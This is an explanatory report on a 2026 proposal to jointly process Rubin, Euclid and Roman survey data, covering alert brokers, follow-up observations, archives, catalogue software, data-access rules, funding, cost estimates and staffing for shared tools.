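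RAPID's team is building the service for Roman alone, and nobody has funded the connection to the brokers. The software may be simple, but it could have to handle many requests. Roman's widest survey will eventually cover an area equal to about 28% of Rubin's main survey. If Rubin sent seven million alerts a night, spread evenly over the sky, about two million could fall in the shared area. Brokers could greatly reduce the number of requests by sending them only for alerts that had passed a filter. The service would also be much less informative across most of the shared sky outside Roman's supernova fields, where Roman will have taken only a few images.

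### Interfaces for AI systems

Rau and colleagues also want AI systems to be able to query the brokers directly. They cite a June 2026 workshop with a session on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use outside data and software. This was apparently the Rubin Broker Summit, *Building blocks for a decade of Rubin operations*, held at Orsay, near Paris, on 15–19 June. The organisers invited all the broker teams, and the timetable included sessions on adding data to alerts, follow-up observations and standards.

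*Alertissimo* (2026) points out that the brokers differ greatly in how users access their features. Someone who wants an AI agent to compare several brokers' classifications may need separate code for each broker. A common protocol would remove much of that work, but it would not make the classifications more accurate. In the example where only 12% of the accepted detections are real, an agent that requested telescope time for every accepted detection would waste most of that time.

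### Asking another telescope to look

Astronomers can recover some information about a transient long after it has faded. If Roman happened to photograph a supernova, they can use forced photometry years later to measure its brightness in those images. But they can't later take a spectrum of the supernova at its peak, or measure its infrared colour on a night when no infrared telescope was observing it.

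Kilonovae, explosions from merging neutron stars, redden quickly because newly formed heavy elements absorb their bluer light, so astronomers need visible and infrared images from the same few days. In microlensing, a planet may cause only a brief change during a longer event. Astronomers have to notice the change while it is happening to measure it with a second telescope.

Some follow-up requests already go to telescopes fully automatically, through BOOM and a program called SkyPortal, according to slides by Coughlin. Rubin sets aside 3% of its time for urgent observations, and MacBride and colleagues recorded how quickly it responded in early tests.

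| Target, 2025 | From the event to the request | From the request to the first exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated merger, 7 July | Not applicable | 11 minutes |
| Interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS, 13 July | Not applicable | 30 minutes |
| Possible black-hole merger, 29 July | 3.9 days | 12 minutes |
| Possible merger involving an object lighter than the Sun, 15 November | 2.4 days | 56 minutes |

Most of the delay came before the request reached the telescope's systems. In November, the software that assesses incoming notices was not running, and the event did not meet the automatic criteria anyway, so people had to decide what to do and submit the request by hand. MacBride and colleagues say many people had the expertise to help during the early tests, but nobody had the authority to choose a plan. Rubin has since set up an advisory board, though the team still wants clearer rules for cases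 that need a human decision.

A request from Rubin to Roman would involve two observatories and several agencies. Neither survey's basic plan includes a way for a Rubin discovery to trigger Roman observations quickly. Rau and colleagues think astronomers could arrange some of these observations through existing procedures for guest observers and urgent requests, but they do not say how long Roman would take to respond.

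Roman should move between neighbouring fields in little more than a minute, so turning the telescope is probably not the main obstacle. But its sunshield limits which part of the sky it can observe at any time. An interruption would also leave a gap in Roman's observations. This would do the most harm during its supernova and microlensing surveys, which depend on regular repeat images.

The example supernova would not need a special request if it exploded during Roman's supernova survey, because Roman would return to that field anyway. Quick repointing matters more for rare events elsewhere, such as a kilonova or a supernova hidden by dust.

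NASA has begun to coordinate such requests among its own space observatories through a project called ACROSS. Rau and colleagues want to extend this coordination to ground-based telescopes such as Rubin, which would require an agreement between NASA and Rubin's sponsors.

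## Access, money and staff

An astronomer who wants matching images of one galaxy from Rubin, Euclid and Roman has to visit three archives. Rubin's images are on the Rubin Science Platform, Euclid's are in an ESA archive, and Roman's are at STScI, which also runs an online workspace called the Roman Research Nexus. Each system works well for its own survey.

The catalogues have no common identifier for the galaxy, so the astronomer has to match its entries by position. The three cut-outs also have different file layouts, pixel sizes and orientations, so the astronomer has to resample the images and check that they line up. This check matters even for carefully calibrated data. Hemmati and colleagues found that resampling had shifted positions in Euclid's near-infrared images by about 3 milliarcseconds.

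IRSA, an archive at Caltech, has tutorials that take users through these steps with simulated Roman and Rubin images. Rau and colleagues say that the method works but is done by hand, one dataset at a time. A team can write a script to repeat the steps for thousands of galaxies, but the next team often writes its own and may handle matching and calibration slightly differently.

### What would replace the manual work

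The International Virtual Observatory Alliance sets technical standards for astronomical archives. These standards already let a program query each archive, but they do not make the surveys' measurements directly comparable.

*Joint Survey Processing of LSST, Euclid and WFIRST* described a "data broker" (unrelated to the alert brokers). A user would enter a position, an area and a range of wavelengths. The data broker would fetch the images from each survey's archive, align them to a common grid and return them with a PSF model that joint-processing software could read.

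Moving the data is a bigger problem for whole surveys than for single galaxies. The 2019 request put the total for the three surveys at about 100 petabytes, or 100 million gigabytes. Test transfers between Caltech and a national supercomputing centre had reached 10 gigabits a second. At that speed, copying everything once would take about two and a half years. Cloud companies also charge for copying data out of their systems. At an assumed price of 5 cents a gigabyte, one full copy would cost $5 million.

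Running the software near the data is therefore usually better. In 2022, Guy and colleagues concluded that Rubin and Euclid data would have to be in the same place to be analysed together effectively. Rau and colleagues now consider this neither realistic nor necessary. They suggest that each survey keep its data in a cloud region that can exchange data easily with the others, so a program could fetch one patch at a time. They also want low-cost shared computing, such as the Open Science Grid or ESA Datalabs, so that astronomers at small institutions can use the data too.

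### Catalogues split by position on the sky

Catalogues are much smaller than images, and software for sharing them is already in use. The HATS format stores a catalogue as many files, each covering one tile of sky. The LSDB program searches and matches catalogues in this format.

HATS uses smaller tiles where the sky is more crowded. If no file may hold more than a million objects, a tile with 600,000 stays whole. A tile in the Milky Way with 12 million objects splits into four tiles of about three million, and each of those splits into four again, which gives 16 files of about 750,000 objects. Every file is then a manageable size, and many computers can work on the files at once.

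Splitting the sky also reduces the work of matching. Comparing every object in one billion-row catalogue with every object in another would take 10¹⁸ comparisons. If each catalogue is split into 1,000 tiles of a million objects, the program only has to compare tiles that cover the same patch of sky. That takes at most 10¹⁵ comparisons, and sorting the objects within each tile reduces the number much further. An object near the edge of a tile may have its match just across the border, so LSDB also loads a narrow strip of the neighbouring tiles.

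LSDB already handles catalogues with billions of sources and supports Rubin's first preview data. Its developers are working with STScI and Caltech's IPAC to provide catalogues in the format it uses. Rau and colleagues want Roman's catalogues to be available in that format from the start, which seems to be one of the cheapest steps in the proposal.

But HATS and LSDB only speed up catalogue matching. They cannot separate two galaxies that Rubin's catalogue lists as one, and they do not supply images.

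### Who may see the data

The three surveys have different rules on access.

| | Who gets the data first | When everyone else gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Researchers at institutions in the United States and Chile, and named researchers elsewhere whose institutions contribute to the survey | Two years after each data release, but alerts are public at once |
| Euclid | Members of the Euclid Consortium | On the date of each public release |
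| Roman | Nobody has exclusive access | As soon as the data have been processed and archived |

These rules delay a public combined product but do not prevent it. According to the 2019 request, its whole plan could work with public data alone. Rubin's two-year restriction would cause most of the delay. Xiangchong Li's funding application gives June 2028 as the date of Rubin's first data release, so those images would become public in mid-2030.

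Astronomers can publish some results, called derived products, while the data behind them are still restricted. According to Guy and colleagues, Rubin's policy defines a derived product as one that nobody could use to recreate the restricted data. A galaxy's redshift probably qualifies, because nobody can recover the brightnesses used to estimate it from that one number, but a sharp image of the galaxy in each of Rubin's filters probably doesn't.

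The two projects need an agreement for products that reveal restricted data. Guy and colleagues proposed terms in 2022 that would have let both communities use joint products while each kept its own advantage. Only the people making the products would have had access to both sets of images. The shared catalogue would have included only objects that both surveys detected, each in several filters, with a signal at least five times the noise.

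That condition would remove many of the objects that make joint detection worthwhile, such as the faint galaxy in the earlier example that appeared only in the combined image.

The terms for image cut-outs were also strict. Each cut-out would go to an approved project for one purpose, with no general collection and no reuse for other research. Those terms would rule out a dataset for training foundation models, because its value depends on reuse. Rau and colleagues request one or a few small fields with no restrictions, which avoids this problem and would release only a tiny part of either survey.

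### The shared data service announced in July 2026

Four weeks before the August proposal appeared, the US Department of Energy announced funding for a service that would provide part of what the proposal describes. Rachel Mandelbaum of Carnegie Mellon University leads the project, with partners at the University of Washington and the SLAC laboratory. The money comes from the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science.

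The service will let researchers search and combine data from several experiments through one platform without moving the data, according to the University of Washington (2026). Carnegie Mellon University's *Powering the Future of Cosmology With AI* says that astronomers will have access through Rubin's US data centre at SLAC and through the American Science Cloud, a new network that links the department's supercomputers and data. The service is also meant to supply data for training foundation models.

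The project extends the work of LINCC Frameworks, the team that developed HATS and LSDB. The DiRAC Institute's *What is LINCC?* describes groups in Seattle and Pittsburgh, each with at least two research scientists and four or five engineers, so the team has at least 12 people. Schmidt Sciences supports the team.

Carnegie Mellon has not published the size of the award. The Department of Energy offered $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months in Phase I of the programme, and $6 million to $15 million over three years in Phase II. Carnegie Mellon's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Lead Three DOE Genesis Mission Awards* implies this is a Phase I award, and the University of Washington describes its four Genesis projects as part of Phase I. If one person costs $250,000 a year including overheads, a Phase I award would pay for three or four people for nine months. The team also gets access to the programme's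 computers and AI models.

The table compares the project with the four requests in the August proposal.

| Request | What the July project adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pixel-level processing | Nothing announced | Funding to process and check the surveys' images together |
| Training dataset for AI | Easier access to existing data | Measurements from one consistent treatment of the images |
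| Common access | One platform for several experiments | A commitment to include Euclid and Roman |
| Long-term jobs | Probably nine months of funding | Permanent posts |

For the project in the third row, Carnegie Mellon's announcement names Rubin, the DESI spectroscopic survey and future observations of the cosmic microwave background, but not Euclid or Roman. The team could add them later and has good reason to, since three of its members, Mandelbaum, Andrew Connolly and François Lanusse, also signed the August proposal.

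Rau and colleagues are still right that nobody has funded a programme to process the real images jointly, at least on the scale of a survey. Small research projects exist. JAISP, for example, trained on images covering about 0.002% of the area that Rubin and Euclid are expected to share. Li's plan covers thousands of square degrees, but its funding is unconfirmed.

Other Genesis projects may help indirectly. *What Makes Up The Universe?* (Bittel, 2026) describes a grant for AI tools to process Rubin-era data. NERSC, one of the department's supercomputing centres, plans for its *Cosmology Data Repository* to offer data from Gaia and several other sky surveys through the American Science Cloud.

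Mandelbaum's team could apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026, the deadline given in NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*. An award of $15 million would pay for about 20 people for three years, close to the team size requested in 2019. But competition will be strong. The department selected 278 projects in July, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. The programme's first round had a budget of $293.76 million, and a second round of that size could fund at most 48 awards of $6 million. Winning an award would meet the proposal's first request only if the application included pixel-level processing.

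### Eleven years of requests

As early as 2015, *The Whole is Greater than the Sum of the Parts* said that joint analysis needed money beyond what the NSF, the Department of Energy and NASA had budgeted for their own surveys. It suggested that members of the three science teams work on the analysis together.

Ranga-Ram Chary and George Helou of Caltech then led a detailed study. Their final report, *Joint Survey Processing of Euclid, Rubin and Roman*, is dated March 2019 but appeared online in 2020. The request to the decadal survey is largely a short version of this report. Chary and Helou proposed one central team that would reprocess the data for the shared sky after each survey's data release and publish the result about three months later.

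The survey teams would have provided about 31 of the 204 work-years. In the busiest five years, the project would have needed about 24 people at a time. The largest task, bringing in the surveys' data and indexing the descriptions that come with them, would have taken about 25 work-years. Writing the software to produce the joint catalogues would have taken about 18.

The request also suggested how to divide the bill:

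- NASA would fund most of the central team, with money or staff from the NSF and the Department of Energy.
- Each survey's sponsors would pay for that survey's share of the work.
- The NSF would pay for much of the outside research through competitive grants.
- The Department of Energy and the NSF would provide time on their supercomputers.

The three agencies already knew about the plan and had discussed it in a joint group. But the infrastructure never followed.

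The plan assumed that Rubin's survey would begin in 2022, four years before it did. The group said that the number of work-years depended largely on the project's length, so if the project had started early, the delay would have made it more expensive. The preparation was still useful. The group tested its ideas on Hubble and Subaru images of two square degrees of the COSMOS field, and three of its members, Helou, Shoubaneh Hemmati and Andreas Faisst, later worked on JAISP.

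The Rubin Observatory's director and the Euclid Consortium's board set up the working group that made the 2022 recommendations. About 350 people joined its online forum. The group recommended 63 joint products, five for general use and 58 for particular kinds of research, and arranged them in stages. The first were to be ready when both telescopes began observing the same sky, which the group expected in 2023. The most complex would follow in about 2029.

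The working group had no say over who would make the products, where they would do it or who would pay, and left those decisions to the two projects. Rubin followed one recommendation by making the Euclid Deep Field South one of its Deep Drilling Fields. But Rau and colleagues say the joint products specified in such studies have not been built.

Each of the three attempts produced a plan that specialists supported, but none gave anyone the budget and authority to carry it out. The August 2026 proposal has the same weakness. It names the kinds of organisation that should act, but doesn't specify a lead agency, a deadline or a budget.

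### What the work might cost

Rau and colleagues say their request would likely cost a small fraction of the more than $6 billion of public investment in the telescopes. Roman accounts for most of that total, while Rubin received more than $800 million for construction.

The older study makes a rough check possible. It gave its estimates in work-years and processor-hours, so the prices in this table are assumptions.

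| | Estimate in the older study | Lower price | Higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 204 work-years | $51 million, at $250,000 each | $71 million, at $350,000 each |
| Computing | 1 billion processor-hours | $30 million, at 3 cents each | $50 million, at 5 cents each |
| Total | | $81 million | $121 million |

The total, spread over 14 years, is between 1% and 2% of $6 billion, so "a small fraction" is reasonable. The staff costs also fit the 2019 request's estimate that the labour would cost about a third as much as NASA's smallest Explorer missions.

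The computing figure is less certain. Producing one set of basic catalogues from the coadds would take about 30 million processor-hours, and the simulations to check them would take about ten times as many. Another 600 million for processing single exposures brought the request to a billion. The final report reached the same total by assuming that 1,000 astronomers a year would use the data. That total was about 100 times the largest allocation the national supercomputing centres had made until then, which went to the Planck satellite.

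Faster software such as JAISP could greatly reduce this, and staff would then make up nearly all of the cost. However, JAISP does not yet measure everything cosmologists need.

On the other hand, the older study's estimate left out hardware and travel, and its plan did not include an AI training dataset or permanent copies of the images in the cloud. A new estimate should also give the cost of the first trial separately, because a funder can decide on a trial of a few million dollars much more easily than on a 14-year programme.

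### Who should be responsible

Rau and colleagues write that the work can't start because no agency is responsible for it. Agencies want their surveys to meet their own requirements before they pay for anything else. To persuade them to fund joint processing sooner, astronomers would have to show how much it improves the results, but they need money to do that.

Grant rules add to the problem. An astronomer who needs Roman and Rubin data equally may have to divide one project between a NASA panel and an NSF panel, each with its own criteria and reports. If one panel rejects its half, the other half may be useless. Rau and colleagues suggest joint calls for proposals in which one agency leads the selection and the other advises. They also want standard templates for agreements between collaborations, and a leader whose main job is work across surveys.

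The proposal's precedent is a grant programme called Theoretical and Computational Astrophysics Networks (TCAN). The 2010 decadal survey found that no funding scheme supported long collaborations between theorists at several institutions. The NSF and NASA responded by setting up TCAN together, and NASA continued it alone after the joint call lapsed.

TCAN shows that two US agencies can create a joint programme when a decadal survey identifies a gap, and how easily one partner can drop out. A lapsed grant scheme mainly affects future applicants, but if an agency left a joint data service, astronomers could lose access to products they were already using. TCAN is a limited guide because it funded research groups, whereas joint processing needs a team that publishes new data every year, and because it did not involve ESA, whose agreement would matter for Euclid.

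Rubin may be a better example, because the NSF and the Department of Energy fund it together. The OpenUniverse simulations are another, since NASA paid for the staff and the Department of Energy provided the supercomputer. Both projects had a definite product and a division of labour.

#### Competing needs

Even a small fraction of $6 billion could fund other work. Rubin's team still has to produce its first full data release, Euclid's has to finish its shape measurements, and Roman's has to learn how its detectors behave in space. Joint processing depends on all of this work, so diverting money from these tasks to fund it could be self-defeating.

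The shortage of specialists may matter more than the money. Few people understand both PSF modelling and deblending, and many of them already work for the surveys. At its peak, the older plan would have needed about four people a year from the survey teams, probably the ones the teams could least easily spare.

Rau and colleagues ask agencies to protect software funding when budgets tighten. That would give the joint work stability, but the agencies would have to make deeper cuts elsewhere, and the proposal does not suggest where.

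#### Letting each survey import the others' data

Alternatively, each survey could bring the others' images into its own software. Euclid's team already does this with ground-based images and plans to add Rubin's. This has a clear advantage over a joint programme because an existing team with a budget and a deadline is responsible for the result.

Rau and colleagues object that the importing team would not know the other camera's faults well enough. This objection is strongest for raw exposures and weaker for finished images that come with good masks and noise maps. Experience with Euclid suggests that importing such finished images works well enough for measuring colours.

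Importing also becomes inefficient as more surveys join. If three surveys each import data from the other two, their teams must build and maintain six connections. A common system needs only three, one for each survey. With ten surveys, importing takes 90 connections and a common system takes ten. Astronomers would also get several combined catalogues, each with its own rules for which objects to include. Those differences could help expose mistakes, but they would make it hard to compare studies based on different catalogues.

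For the next few years, importing seems a reasonable way to get better colours and redshifts, but it would not give cosmologists the joint detection and shape measurements that Rau and colleagues want for weak lensing.

#### The authors' own interests

The proposal relies heavily on earlier community studies that some of its own authors helped write. At least eight of the 27 authors signed the 2019 request or belonged to the 2022 working group or the committee that oversaw it. Some would also be obvious candidates for the new money, and Rau works in philanthropy, a sector the proposal asks for help.

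Most of the people who understand joint processing also want to do it, as is normal in a specialised field. The number of supportive reports is therefore weak evidence of how many independent experts agree. Funders could ask specialists outside the project to set the tests for a first trial and judge the results.

### Jobs for people who build shared tools

Universities hire and promote astronomers mostly for their published research. Someone who spends three years writing software that hundreds of colleagues use may have fewer papers than a competitor who used it. Rau and colleagues say that building shared tools is therefore a poor career choice, especially for people who combine astronomy, software engineering and machine learning and could earn a living outside astronomy.

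Observatories employ permanent software staff, but only for their own telescopes. Rau and colleagues say that even the most successful software teams in the field have fixed-term funding and no way to continue once it ends. When such a team breaks up, its code may remain available, but nobody has the job of adapting it to the next data release.

Rau and colleagues propose jobs in which people are expected to produce the shared software, rules for citing software so that it counts towards promotion, and employers that can commit for many years. Universities could create joint appointments between astronomy and computer science departments. Rau and colleagues mention research software engineers, whom some universities already employ, and the LSST Discovery Alliance's Catalyst fellowships as models.

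Philanthropies can create such posts faster than agencies, as Schmidt Sciences did with LINCC Frameworks. But their grants usually last a few years, while Rubin's survey will last ten. A philanthropic grant could pay for the first trial and the team's early years, provided an agency or university agreed at the outset to take over the salaries if the trial succeeded.

Rau and colleagues also ask universities and computing centres to replace their processors regularly, because the usual practice of buying equipment once at the start of a project does not suit software that runs on fast-changing graphics processors. They ask astronomers to use existing platforms, such as NASA's Fornax and the Rubin Science Platform, before building new ones. This would save money and reduce the number of systems that the few available engineers have to maintain.
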